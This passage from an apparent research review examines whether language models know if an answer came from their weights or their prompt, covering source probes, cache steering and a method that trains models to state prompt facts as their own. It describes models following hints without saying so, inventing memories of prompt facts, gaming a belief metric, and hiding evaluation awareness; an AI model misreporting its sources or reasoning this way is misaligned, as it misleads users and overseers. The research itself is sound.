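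*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that false passages persuaded models more easily when they were about facts that never change than when they were about facts that change regularly. The right temperature for a sponge cake hardly changes, so a passage may override it more easily than we would expect for such a familiar fact. *Task Matters* (2025) finds that conflicts between a passage and a model's stored knowledge do little harm in tasks that need little knowledge and much more in tasks that depend on it. It also warns that a model acting as judge may be biased by its own stored knowledge, which could affect any study where a model that has learned the 350°F figure scores answers about cakes.

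Even an irrelevant passage can change an answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites work on six models that, when an unrelated text came first, disregarded their learned answers in over 60% of cases. The effect was smaller in *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026), which tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 113 questions it could answer from memory. The model kept its stored answer 88% of the time after an unrelated passage and 31% after a passage that contradicted the answer.

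When the passage agreed with the stored answer, Llama gave that answer 99% of the time, but this doesn't show whether the answer came from the passage or the weights. Yu and colleagues call this problem the attribution blind spot. It also arises if someone gives the copy with the implanted cake belief a passage that also recommends 450°F. Swapping in a passage that recommends 350°F would show whether the copy follows a passage that contradicts its implanted belief, but not where its earlier answer of 450°F came from.

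### Training a source probe

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, avoid conflicts by trying to ensure that only one source can supply each answer. Their method has five steps:

1. *Choose a name.* They take passages from 20,000 Wikipedia pages and select up to three names in each, such as those of people or places.
2. *Test recall.* They check whether the model can produce the name without reading it, using a question, a dialogue in which one speaker has forgotten the name, and an unfinished text. One success is enough to count the name as known. This makes it less likely that a supposedly unknown name is in the weights after all.
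3. *Leave one source.* If the model knows the name, a second model removes every mention of it from the passage. If the model doesn't know the name, it stays in the passage and the second model removes a different one, so that a missing name gives no clue to the source.
4. *Record the answer.* The passage ends with a cue for the model to supply the name. Brink and colleagues record the activations at the first token of the reply and at the last token of the name.
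5. *Train the classifier.* It learns to predict from these activations whether the model recalled the name or read it.

For example, a model that knows who was king of England during the Battle of Evesham would get a passage about the battle that omits Henry III's name, so it would have to recall the name. A model that doesn't know would get a passage that includes the name.

Brink and colleagues built between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Their main probe combines the layers instead of relying on one:

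*h̄* = Σℓ αℓ*h*ℓ and *p* = σ(*w* · *h̄* + *b*)

Here *h*ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ, and *p* is the estimated probability that the model recalled the answer. Training sets the direction *w*, the constant *b* and the layer weights αℓ, which are positive and add up to 1. The function σ converts the score into a probability, as in a truth probe.

They measure success by *macro-F1*. For each source,

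F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

where *P* is the share of the probe's labels for that source that are correct, and *R* is the share of that source's examples that the probe finds. Macro-F1 is the average for the two sources. The table gives the range across the three models.

| Classifier | First token of the reply | Last token of the name |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.84 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Weighted layers | 0.91–0.92 | 0.94–0.96 |
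| Weighted layers with a small neural network | 0.92–0.93 | 0.95–0.96 |

Classifiers given only the text of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.67. The text contained some useful information because passages about well-known things use somewhat different vocabulary, but the activations clearly contained more.

That comparison doesn't rule out that the probe only detects whether the name in the answer also appears in the passage. In the training data, the model read the name if it was in the passage and recalled it if it wasn't, so a classifier that saw both the passage and the answer could label nearly every example correctly by searching for the name. The text classifiers scored low, but they saw only the passages and couldn't make this check.

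### Testing the probe for shortcuts

The probe also reached accuracies between 0.92 and 0.99 on two outside sets of questions, one with a paragraph containing the answer and one without a paragraph. But a probe could do well on this pair just by detecting whether there was a paragraph. Brink and colleagues ran three further tests to check for such shortcuts.

One test paired questions the model could answer from memory with unrelated paragraphs. The probe attributed 92% of the answers to the weights, so it wasn't simply responding to the presence of a paragraph.

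*Both sources available.* When the model was given a paragraph containing an answer already stored in its weights, the probe attributed 87.1% of the answers to the context. The probe therefore wasn't simply detecting that the weights contained the fact. The 87.1% doesn't measure accuracy, because nobody knows which source the model used. The model may usually take an answer from the context when one is there, or the probe may be reacting to the repeated words.

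As a decoy, they put the correct answer into a paragraph about something else. The main probe's accuracy fell to 72%, and the small neural network version fell to 54%, barely better than guessing. The main probe therefore detects more than whether the answer appears in the context, but that appearance can still mislead it. If the model copy with the implanted cake belief had a passage in its context about baking pizza at 450°F, the probe might wrongly identify that passage as the source of the cake temperature.

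Some evidence also suggests that the probe's labels correspond to real differences in how the model answers. When a question required the model's own knowledge but the probe indicated that the model had relied on a misleading passage, the risk of a wrong answer was up to about 70% higher. When a question required the passage but the model relied on its weights, the risk was about 30% higher.

When Brink and colleagues tested the probe on contradictory prompts, it scored 0.77 to 0.81, compared with 0.64 to 0.76 for an earlier probe, even though only the earlier one was trained on conflicts. They argue that training on conflicts mixes up the source of an answer with how a model settles a contradiction. But performance varied by subject. The probe for Mistral scored only 0.37 on facts about companies and their products, which hardly appear in the training data.

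This matters for the cake claim because Brink and colleagues excluded quantities when choosing names. A probe trained to follow "Henry III" may not work on "450°F". It would be better to train the probe on other numbers, such as melting points and mountain heights, and to include plenty of decoys.

### Asking the model for its source

A model's answers sometimes name their source without the user asking. Sutradhar and Roger found that when the original Qwen3-8B followed a false fact in its prompt, its answers almost always mentioned where the fact came from. Similarly, a copy of the model with the cake claims in its prompt might write "according to the information provided" before recommending 450°F. But training can remove such remarks, so their absence is weak evidence that the answer came from the weights.

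Researchers can also ask a model directly where an answer came from, although its accuracy can drop quickly. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave six models pairs of words. The user supplied the second word in some pairs, and the model generated it in others. When they asked about the source within the same trial, the models identified their own words every time. When they asked only after a whole block of pairs, and gave no feedback, the models were right about 38% of their own words and 76% of the user's. With two possible answers, 38% is worse than guessing, because the models tended to attribute words to the user.

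All these words were in the conversation before the question, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model can distinguish its weights from its context. It still gives a reason to ask for the source of the cake temperature right after the answer rather than at the end of a long discussion.

### How a model produces a source report

*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) investigates what a source report depends on by altering a model's *key-value cache*. As a model processes a token, each layer computes two kinds of vector, *keys* and *values*. The keys help determine how much attention later tokens give to that token, and the values carry the information that later tokens receive from it. The software stores these vectors in the cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token.

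The cached vectors for a word depend on what came before it. The question "How hot should the oven be for a cake?" therefore has different vectors after a passage about baking than after one about snow, even though the words are the same. This makes three explanations of a source report possible:

- *Looking back.* The model checks the document again to see whether it contains the answer.
- *Checking against its knowledge.* The model judges whether the answer fits what it knows. If 450°F conflicts with its knowledge, it credits the document.
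- *Reading a trace.* The model uses information that it left in the cache while it processed the question and wrote the answer.

To test these explanations, Afendulev and colleagues started with 155 simple facts, such as capitals and chemical symbols. They wrote seven one-sentence documents for each fact, including true, false and irrelevant ones. All the documents for a fact had the same number of tokens, so that cached vectors from one run would fit into the same positions in another. They tested four OLMo and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion weights. After answering, each model had to label the source of its answer as "context" or "knowledge".

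The researchers gave a model a document saying that the capital of France is Tokyo, and the model answered "Tokyo". They then deleted the document's cached vectors, or replaced them with those of an irrelevant document, and left the vectors for the question and answer unchanged. The model still reported "context" as the source of its answer in every case, although it could quote the replacement document. In the reverse test, they inserted a document stating the correct answer after the model had answered from memory. The model never changed its report from "knowledge" to "context". It was therefore not identifying the source simply by looking back at the document.

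Next they paired runs with the same question and answer but different documents. In one run, a model answered "Paris" after reading that Paris is the capital of France, and reported "context" as the source. In the other, it answered "Paris" after reading a sentence about snow, and reported "knowledge". Copying the cached vectors for the question and answer from one run into the other always transferred the report. The answer and the recipient's document stayed the same, so neither the document nor a check of the answer against the model's knowledge could explain the new report by itself.

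Copying the vectors for the question alone was less reliable. In one test on the 32-billion-weight Qwen model, it changed only 14% of reports from "context" to "knowledge". The trace seems to be spread across the question and the answer, in proportions that differ between models.

The results were nearly as clear with Wikipedia paragraphs. Changing the document left at least 98.4% of "context" reports unchanged, and transplants transferred 97.2% to 100% of reports.

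**Steering the report.** In the two smaller models, Afendulev and colleagues looked for a direction in the cached values that corresponds to the source. At each layer, they calculated

*d* = mean(*V* after a supporting document) − mean(*V* after an irrelevant document)

where *V* is the average value vector over the question or the answer. They then edited new runs by setting *V*′ = *V* ± α*d*, where α is the strength of the edit. Adding *d* pushed reports towards "context" and subtracting it pushed them towards "knowledge". At α = 3, this reversed between 98.9% and 100% of reports, including reports about kinds of facts that they hadn't used to find the direction. Random directions of the same size reversed at most 1.1%.

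These directions and similar ones for the keys also explain most of the transplant's effect. Copying only the part of the cached vectors that lies along these directions changed 97.9% of reports in OLMo and all reports in Qwen. Copying everything except that part changed only 1.1% in OLMo and none in Qwen.

The value directions affect which source a model uses as well as its later report of that source. The researchers steered the models along these directions while the models were answering. When the models were told to use the document, steering towards memory switched 71% of OLMo's answers and 51% of Qwen's. When they were told to prefer memory, steering towards the document switched 85% of OLMo's answers and 73% of Qwen's. Random directions also switched 24% of OLMo's answers towards the document, so only part of that effect on OLMo is specific to the fitted direction.

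### Why this doesn't make source reports accurate

These experiments show what a source report depends on, but not how often such reports are right. Afendulev and colleagues kept only the runs in which the model gave the expected answer and report before any editing. This made sense for studying the mechanism because each edit had a known starting point, but it removed most of the mistakes that a test of accuracy would need to count.

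For some runs, the correct report is also unknown. When a model has already learned that Paris is the capital of France and a document in its context says the same, Afendulev and colleagues expected it to report "context". But the model might have recalled the answer and made little use of the document. The trace may record only that a suitable document was available, not that the model used it, and they leave this question open. They also used only one wording of the source question.

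Someone chatting with a model can't repeat the first experiment by deleting the baking passage and resubmitting the conversation, because the software would compute new vectors for the question and answer without the passage, and the trace might disappear. The model could then output "knowledge" as the source of a 450°F answer that it had copied from the passage. An auditor should therefore ask for the source while the original conversation is intact.

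### What to expect from an implanted fact

Brink et al. and Afendulev et al. studied facts from ordinary pretraining and facts in the context, not facts implanted by fine-tuning, so we can only infer how their methods would treat an implanted fact. A source probe learns to distinguish answers recalled from the weights from answers read in the context. With an empty prompt, the implanted cake copy's 450°F answer can't come from the context, so the probe should label it as coming from the weights, just as it would label the original model's 350°F. A source report of "knowledge" would be correct for either copy.

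| Copy | Passage in the context | Answer | Expected label from the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 350°F | Weights |
| Prompted | Recommends 450°F for cakes | 450°F | Context |
| Implanted | None | 450°F | Weights |
| Implanted | Recommends 450°F for cakes | 450°F | Probably context |
| Implanted | Recommends 450°F for pizza | 450°F | Weights, but with more errors |

If this is right, source probes and source reports can distinguish a prompted fact from a stored one, but not an implanted fact from genuine knowledge. Source probes would be most useful when an experimenter can read the activations but can't remove the prompt and ask again, for instance when using a recording of an earlier run.

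A probe trained on the original model might also fail on the implanted copy, because fine-tuning changes the activations it reads. Brink and colleagues warn that retraining a model often means retraining its probe. Fine-tuning can also change which source the model uses. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites work in which training a model on answers it already knew made it rely more on its weights. The safest approach is to train a new probe on the implanted copy and check it on genuine facts and on prompted facts about other subjects before applying it to cakes. Adding a model to Brink and colleagues' existing dataset takes about ten hours on one graphics processor, and generating the text cost them $2.33.

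Distinguishing an implanted fact from genuine knowledge takes a classifier trained on examples of both. *Has this Fact been Edited?* trains such classifiers to detect facts edited directly into the weights. Their F1 scores ranged from 53.6% for one editing method to 98% for another that greatly increased the model's confidence in the new answers. The same test on an unedited model scored between 46% and 50%. The paper leaves facts implanted by fine-tuning to future work, and its scores vary so widely that they give little basis for predicting how detectable those facts would be.

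*How to Make LLMs Forget* (2024) describes a similar classifier for facts changed through the prompt. It uses only the ten highest next-token probabilities. These probabilities are easier to obtain than activations, but an unusually confident answer could have several causes. A classifier that had learned to recognise confidence would need testing on both cake copies before anyone used it to tell them apart.

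One might also show the implanted copy one of its own training documents and look for internal signs of familiarity. An earlier paper by Yu and colleagues seemed to support this. They compared activations with and without a passage in the context, and could distinguish training passages from others with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.95. But they had used the passages' dates to infer which ones were in the training data, so the method may have detected differences between older and newer text. When Yu and colleagues later used verified records of the training data, the AUROCs were about 0.51, close to guessing.

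The later result doesn't rule out a weak signal. Its test on an OLMo model had a good chance of detecting an effect only if the AUROC was at least 0.57. The cake documents might also leave a stronger trace than an ordinary web page, because thousands of them repeat the same claim.

With access to the training data, an auditor can look for the claim directly. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) counted how often particular names appeared in OLMo 2's published training data. An auditor could search similar data for cake recipes at 450°F. If the claim were common in a later fine-tuning set but almost absent from the pretraining data, that would be much better evidence that someone had implanted it than a source probe could provide.

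## Models trained to treat prompt facts as their own knowledge

Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned a single model to accept any fact that appears in a particular tag in its prompt, including facts that its training documents never mention. Such a model can write 450°F as if it had always known it, even though a search of its training data for the cake claim would find nothing. The claim comes from the prompt, but the model accepts it because of a tendency trained into its weights. Its answers can look much like those of a copy with the fact implanted.

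The method, called *prompt-conditioned SDF*, is meant to produce the effect of synthetic document fine-tuning without a new training run for each fact.

### One training run for many facts

Each training example starts with a system prompt containing only a tag with one fact in it. A synthetic document that takes the fact for granted follows directly. In one example, the tag said that the Juno spacecraft had found Jupiter's Great Red Spot completely gone in December 2026, and the document was a wistful column titled "Goodbye to the Great Red Spot". For a fact *f* and a document *x*, training reduces

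L = −Σₜ log P(*x*ₜ | tag(*f*), *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

where the sum covers only the document's tokens. The model reads the tag but never learns to write it, just as with the masked prefix DOCTAG. But DOCTAG is the same for every document, whereas this tag states the fact that the document assumes.

In ordinary SDF, storing 450°F in the weights helps the model predict the next baking article. If the tag already gives the temperature, the model can read it from the tag, so storing it is less useful. Across a thousand different facts, the most useful thing for the model to learn is to read the tag and continue as if its contents were common knowledge.

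The main training set covered 1,025 false facts from 31 fields, including cooking. Most facts had nearly 500 documents each. Some stated the fact outright, while others mentioned it in passing or assumed it as background. An editing pass removed hedging and any allusion to the true facts.

Training on these documents alone also made the model mention the tag and assert false facts when there was no tag, so Sutradhar and Roger added several other kinds of examples. The contents below are illustrative.

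| Tag | What follows it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Cakes bake at 450°F | A document that assumes this | Teaches the model to use the tagged fact |
| Yeast makes bread rise | A document that assumes this | Stops the tag from becoming a sign of falsehood |
| None, or an empty one | An ordinary request, with the original model's answer | Keeps the model unchanged when it has no fact to follow |
| Cakes bake at 450°F | A request about tax forms, with the original model's answer | Teaches the model to ignore irrelevant facts |

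The extra examples mattered a great deal. When trained on documents alone at the lowest of three learning rates, the model asserted false facts without the tag at a rate of 0.56, compared with a reference figure of 0.10 for single-fact SDF. At the highest learning rate, this leakage reached 0.77. So a low learning rate, which Sutradhar and Roger also needed, did not prevent leakage by itself.

If the training works as intended, this model should get the same result on the fresh-conversation test as any prompted copy. It should go back to 350°F when the experimenter deletes the tag, and recommend 250°F if the experimenter writes that in the tag instead. The test can therefore show correctly that the claim comes from the prompt without detecting what is unusual about the model, which is how it presents the claim while the tag is there.

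The method also damaged the model less than single-fact SDF did. The model's scores on three capability benchmarks stayed within noise of the original's, and it kept a separation of 0.842 on the real-or-fictional test with invented names.

### Why answers that name the prompt don't count

Sutradhar and Roger's belief rate, which leaves out answers that credit the tag or the system prompt, is the product of two quantities:

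belief rate = P(follows the fact) × P(doesn't name the prompt | follows the fact)

A judge model reads both the written reasoning and the final answer, and a mention in either place disqualifies the response.

This rule makes a large difference for the original Qwen3-8B. In one test, Sutradhar and Roger put each of 80 false facts in the tag and collected eight responses per fact. The model followed the fact in 30% of responses, but did so without naming the prompt in only 8%. Counting every response that followed the fact would make the model appear to believe a fair number of the facts, when it was mostly telling the user what its prompt contained.

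If a model mentions the prompt, that is good evidence that it used it, but the lack of a mention is much weaker evidence that it didn't. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) measured how often 12 open-weight reasoning models acknowledge a hint that changed their answer. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with various hints pointing to a wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model switched to that option, then had a judge check whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

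The models acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints that had influenced them. One kind of hint, a metadata tag that supposedly contained the answer key, is fairly close to a tag containing a fact. The models acknowledged this tag 69.9% of the time when it influenced them. The rest of the time they followed it without saying so, though nobody had trained them to treat tags as knowledge.

A rough keyword count found that models acknowledged the prompt as their source in about 87.5% of their reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the rates were 93% and zero. Someone who saw only this model's sponge cake recipe might conclude that it knew the 450°F figure, although its reasoning attributed the figure to the prompt.

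The result also depends on the judge. Young's main judge checked whether the reasoning relied on the hint, while a second procedure first searched for telltale phrases. For Qwen3.5-27B, the main judge found acknowledgment in 68.3% of cases and the second procedure in 98.9%. A belief rate that excludes acknowledgments could therefore change considerably with the judge's instructions.

One of Sutradhar and Roger's own examples is borderline. The tag contained the claim that Mark Zuckerberg invented Python in 2015, and the user asked for a number of years "based on this account". In its reasoning, the model attributed the date to "the given account". The judge still counted the answer as not naming the prompt, perhaps because the model was repeating the user's phrase.

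The rule can also understate belief in events after the knowledge cutoff. When the prompt is a model's only source for an event, it is natural for its answer to cite the prompt. A low belief rate for these facts can therefore reflect openness about the source rather than doubt about the claim.

### Rewarding answers that leave out the source

After the document training, the model still sometimes wrote "the provided facts state" before using a fact. Sutradhar and Roger tried to remove these remarks with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

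Each prompt contained a tagged false fact and a direct or indirect question about it. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it treated the fact as true and never named the tag or system prompt, and 0 otherwise. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the training method, called GRPO, compared them with one another. In its usual form, the method gives answer *i* an advantage of

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) / *s*

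where *r*ᵢ is the answer's reward, *r̄* is the average reward for the eight answers and *s* is their standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose that two of eight answers give 450°F without mentioning the tag, and the other six mention it or give 350°F. The average reward is 0.25 and *s* is about 0.43, so the two silent answers get an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6.

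If all eight answers get the same reward, the model has no difference in reward to learn from. This is probably one reason to begin with prompt-conditioned SDF, since the original model rarely produces the rewarded answer.

As before, Sutradhar and Roger mixed in ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact, and in those cases rewarded the model for matching the original model's answer. An earlier version of the training raised the belief rate on new facts from 6% to 90%, but it also made the model's other answers less like the original model's, even without a tag. They fixed this by adding everyday instructions and mathematics problems, with the original model's answers, to both stages of training.

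### Facts the model had never seen

The most striking result concerns facts that the training documents left out. On simple questions about new facts, the original Qwen3-8B had a belief rate of 0.09. This rose to 0.65 after training on documents about 100 facts and to 0.86 after training on 10,000. Between those two points, the rate rises roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of *n*, the number of training facts:

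belief rate ≈ 0.44 + 0.105 × log₁₀ *n*

Each tenfold increase in the number of facts adds about ten percentage points. This trend must level off before around 200,000 facts, where it would pass 100%. It also doesn't fit the start of training-set growth, since most of the improvement comes with the first 100 facts. The model seems to learn early to go along with the tag, and then to do so more reliably as the examples become more varied.

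The headline figures probably include some answers that mention the prompt. Counting only answers that don't, Sutradhar and Roger elsewhere report about 0.54 at 100 facts and 0.76 at 4,000 for the same trained models. Both sets of figures rise with the number of facts.

Each fact had 100 documents, so training on more facts also meant training on more documents, and the improvement might have come from the extra documents rather than the variety of facts. In another experiment, Sutradhar and Roger kept the number of facts at 40 and varied the number of documents per fact. The belief rate on new facts rose from 0.21 with one document per fact to 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500, a gain of only 11 points from a 500-fold increase in documents. Variety therefore seems to matter more than repetition, although the comparison is rough because the two experiments used different test facts.

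Most of the new facts came from the same collection as the training facts, and the same language model had written them, so the trained models might partly have learned to recognise its style. To check, Sutradhar and Roger took 25 false claims from each of two public datasets, such as "Kuching is a province of Taiwan." With 100 training facts, the belief rate was about 0.16 on these claims and 0.54 on claims from their own collection. With 4,000, the rates were about 0.6 and 0.76. Training on more facts narrowed the gap, so a small training set would be a poor guide to how the method handles claims from elsewhere.

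The belief rate also depends on the claim's format. When Sutradhar and Roger replaced the single sentence in the tag with a news article or policy document making the same claim, Qwen3-8B's belief rate fell from 0.77 to about 0.4, because the model named its source more often. After reinforcement learning, the rate stayed at 0.69 or above in every format. A full universe context about cakes in the tag is therefore likely to produce more mentions of the prompt than one line about 450°F, at least before reinforcement learning.

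#### A larger model that keeps naming its source

Qwen3.6-27B, a newer model with more than three times as many weights, gave a very different result. After document training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, it followed about 90% of new tagged facts, but its belief rate without naming the prompt stayed at or below 0.2. With the cake claim in its tag, such a model would usually recommend 450°F and attribute the figure to the prompt.

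Greater capability might make a model better at noticing that a claim comes from its context. Sutradhar and Roger suggest that stronger prior knowledge and better introspection could make beliefs harder to install. But this evidence comes from one model, which differs from Qwen3-8B in training as well as size. Young found no strong relation between a model's size and how often it acknowledged hints. Qwen3.5-27B, a close relative, mentioned hints in 99.3% of its reasoning by the keyword count and in 79.9% of its final answers, so recent Qwen models may be unusually likely to mention what influenced them. Either way, the results from the 8-billion-weight model are a poor basis for predicting how the same training would affect the strongest current models.

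### Comparison with single-fact SDF

Sutradhar and Roger compared the tagged-fact models with 25 ordinary SDF models, each trained on one of the test facts. All of them started from Qwen3-8B.

| Test | After document training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Causal implications and Fermi estimates | Close to single-fact SDF, except on events after the knowledge cutoff | Names the prompt less often |
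| Downstream tasks | Behind, because it names the prompt far more often | Somewhat better, but still behind |
| Questions that presuppose the truth | Behind for every category of fact | Slightly lower |
| Push-back over three turns | Behind | Higher, but still behind |

At its best, the tagged-fact model produces the same kind of elaboration as an implanted one. When its tag stated that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, Qwen3-8B began its reasoning by claiming to *remember* this, then calculated the company's age. When told that Apple's own history places its founding in Cupertino in 1976, an OLMo model trained the same way answered that a 2006 rebranding campaign had caused the confusion, and made up details about it. A copy with 450°F in its tag might "remember" the temperature from standard baking references, which would be a false report of the source, since the figure was in its prompt.

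Events after the knowledge cutoff are the easiest facts to implant by SDF, because nothing in the weights contradicts them. But when they were placed in the tag, they did worse than single-fact SDF on every test, because the model kept attributing them to its context.

The untouched model held to a tagged false fact under push-back in 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% after document training and 55% after reinforcement learning. The increase over the untouched model is far too large to be chance. It also can't come from the model failing to mention the source, since the push-back judge records only which claim the model finally endorses. The difference between 47% and 55% is less certain because it is based on 320 conversations about 80 facts.

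The comparison favors the new method in two ways. First, the single-fact models were each trained on 10,000 documents, a quarter of the number Slocum and colleagues normally use, and belief in egregious claims like the cake one keeps growing with more documents than that. Second, the untouched model received only the bare fact in a tag, whereas Slocum and colleagues gave their prompted copy the most persuasive of 20 system prompts. A well-written argument for 450°F might have held up in more than 0.6% of conversations.

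Sutradhar and Roger hoped to use the method for safety evaluations. Their first trials were based on a scenario where a model can resort to blackmail, and putting facts in the tag had no clear advantage over putting them in an ordinary system prompt.

### Acceptance or obedience

The training may have taught the model to treat the tag as an instruction rather than to believe its contents. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that models sometimes treat an implausible fact, stated flatly, as an instruction to role-play. Prompt-conditioned SDF could be a larger version of that researcher's ten worked examples with absurd system prompts. It would teach the same lesson using a thousand facts and store it in the weights, instead of using ten examples in the context.

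The training examples do differ in that they are documents, with no user to please or instruction to follow, and the writer of a baking column that assumes 450°F isn't pretending. Role-play is therefore a less obvious reading of the task, but still a possible one. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge this problem for facts about the model's own situation, such as whether it is in a test. They don't claim that the model believes those facts, because it would behave the same way if it were just going along with the prompt.

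A useful further test would be to tell the model to answer according to what it actually believes, as Slocum and colleagues told theirs. If a model with 450°F in its tag then went back to 350°F, it would be behaving like the model that they had told to pretend. The push-back test is less informative here because the user disputes the claim without telling the model to stop relying on its prompt.

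### When the measure becomes the target

Reinforcement learning makes the belief rate harder to interpret, because the model is rewarded for almost the same thing the rate measures. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that the model could learn to stop mentioning the tag without believing the fact any more than before.

The problem is easiest to see as a question of evidence. Suppose a model gives 450°F and doesn't mention its prompt. The odds that it accepts the claim, as opposed to merely following it, are

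odds after = odds before × P(silent | accepts) / P(silent | merely follows)

In a hypothetical example, a model might stay silent in 90% of cases where it accepts the claim and 10% of cases where it merely follows it. Silence then multiplies the odds of acceptance by nine. If reinforcement learning raises these figures to 95% and 90%, silence multiplies the odds by only about 1.06. The belief rate has gone up, but each silent answer now provides almost no evidence of belief.

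Some of the failed training runs show how easily a model can get a high belief score without holding the belief. When the learning rate was too high, the model wrote almost no reasoning in any response, which left little room to mention the tag there, and its belief rate reached 1.0. Requiring at least 200 characters of reasoning didn't solve the problem. Nearly all of the shortest passages that met the requirement reached the answer with little actual reasoning, and Sutradhar and Roger found that 17% of the responses that passed weren't genuine expressions of belief.

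Another version of the reward gave some credit to answers that referred to the prompt indirectly. The model then followed the tagged facts 95% of the time, but on direct questions about new facts, it named the prompt in 78% to 93% of those answers. When indirect references earned nothing, the rate of following a fact without naming the prompt recovered to only about 54%. The model's behavior closely followed the exact wording of the rule, as one would expect if it were learning how to phrase its answers.

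Tests that the reward didn't cover are more informative, and their results are mixed. The model named its source less often on tasks left out of the reinforcement learning, and it stood by its claims slightly more often when challenged. But it did slightly worse on questions that presuppose the truth. A deeper belief should have helped there too, because a model that really took 450°F to be standard would have more reason to correct a user who assumes 350°F.

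In a separate experiment, training suppressed a model's statements that it was being evaluated but left its recognition of evaluation largely intact. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, used synthetic documents to teach Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign, §, in its answer whenever it believes it is being evaluated. They then trained it on edited responses whose reasoning never discussed evaluation or the sign.

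On MMLU, a set of academic multiple-choice questions, the original model remarked in 34.5% of its reasoning that it was answering a test question. The trained model did so in only 17%, yet it put the sign in 99.7% of its answers when its system prompt identified it as one of the models described in the documents. Counting only the remarks would have suggested that the trained model recognised tests less often. The sign worked much less well on safety tests such as HarmBench, where it appeared in at most 5% of answers unless the prompt said that the model was under evaluation. It is therefore best seen as a marker for exam-style questions, and recognising such a question is different from believing a fact. The parallel with Sutradhar and Roger's model is that both were trained in a way that acts directly on what the model mentions.

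Grading a model's reasoning doesn't always have such a visible effect. OpenAI accidentally graded the reasoning of several released models during training and found no clear sign that it became less useful for monitoring, though it expects that enough of this pressure would make it so. Sutradhar and Roger deliberately applied the pressure to the same remarks that their measure counts.

An experimenter could estimate how high a belief rate a model can reach just by hiding that it is pretending. They would give one copy of the model a system prompt telling it to pretend that cakes bake at 450°F, and use reinforcement learning to reward it for never mentioning the pretence. If this copy, which was told to pretend, scored as high as the tagged-fact model, the tagged-fact model's score would be no evidence of belief.

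## Reading words of doubt in the middle layers

A model may internally represent a claim in its prompt as false even if its output never mentions the prompt. To check for this, Sutradhar and Roger decoded activations from the middle layers into words and counted those meaning "false" or "wrong". Just after the model processes the false fact, this count distinguishes an ordinary prompted fact from an implanted one, which the standard truth probe usually failed to do.

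### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The *logit lens*, one of the tools for decoding activation differences, treats the activation *h*ℓ from a middle layer ℓ as if it came from the last:

logit lens(*h*ℓ) = softmax(*W* · norm(*h*ℓ))

Each row of *W* produces one token's score, norm rescales the activation to a standard size, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The online explainer *J-Space* describes the top word as the one the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing. But those layers change the activation a great deal, and if they move the information for "wrong" from one direction to another, the logit lens reads the wrong direction.

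The *Jacobian lens*, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrects for this. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Here it records how much each number in the final activation changes when someone slightly changes each number in the middle one. For every layer, Gurnee and colleagues average these tables into one matrix:

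*J*ℓ = E[∂*h*final(*t*′) / ∂*h*ℓ(*t*)]

lens(*h*ℓ) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*ℓ*h*ℓ))

The average E covers 1,000 prompts, every token position *t*, and every position *t*′ from *t* onwards. A word therefore ranks high if the activation tends to make the model say it, immediately or later in the text. Averaging over many prompts removes effects that depend on one context.

An invented example shows how the lenses differ. Suppose each activation has two numbers, which the last layer uses as the scores for "right" and "wrong", in that order. The logit lens decodes a middle-layer activation of (3, 1) as "right". But suppose the later layers, on average, move the first number into second place and put twice the second number into first place. Multiplying by *J*ℓ then gives (2, 3), so the Jacobian lens correctly ranks "wrong" first.

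The lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model, and in the last few layers it mainly shows the word the model is about to output. So *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, always takes its readings two-thirds of the way through the model.

### Counting words for "false"

Sutradhar and Roger fitted a lens to the original Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, using just 24 short reasoning texts. They then drew up a list *F* of 15 English and 35 Chinese words, because Qwen's activations decode into both languages. The falsity score is

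score = average over tokens *t* and layers ℓ of |Top10(*t*, ℓ) ∩ *F*|

where Top10(*t*, ℓ) is the set of ten highest-ranked words for that token and layer. The main figures cover layers 16 to 28. A score of 0 means that no listed word ever reached the top ten, and a score of 10 would mean that nothing else did.

They first measured this score while the models were writing their answers. This was a problem with the original model, which usually doesn't accept a false fact and so writes a different answer. So they gave it answers written by the model trained to accept tagged facts, but it might then have been reacting to another model's mistakes.

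A second set of readings avoids this problem by starting where the tag closes and stopping before the user's message, when the model has processed the whole fact but has not yet received a question.

| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Single-fact SDF | The false fact it was trained on | 0.006 |
| Single-fact SDF | False facts implanted in other models | 0.324 |
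| Prompt-conditioned SDF | False | 0.013 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | True | 0.010 |

The original model's score on false facts was about one listed word for every two readings. It peaked at layer 24, exactly two-thirds of the way through the model.

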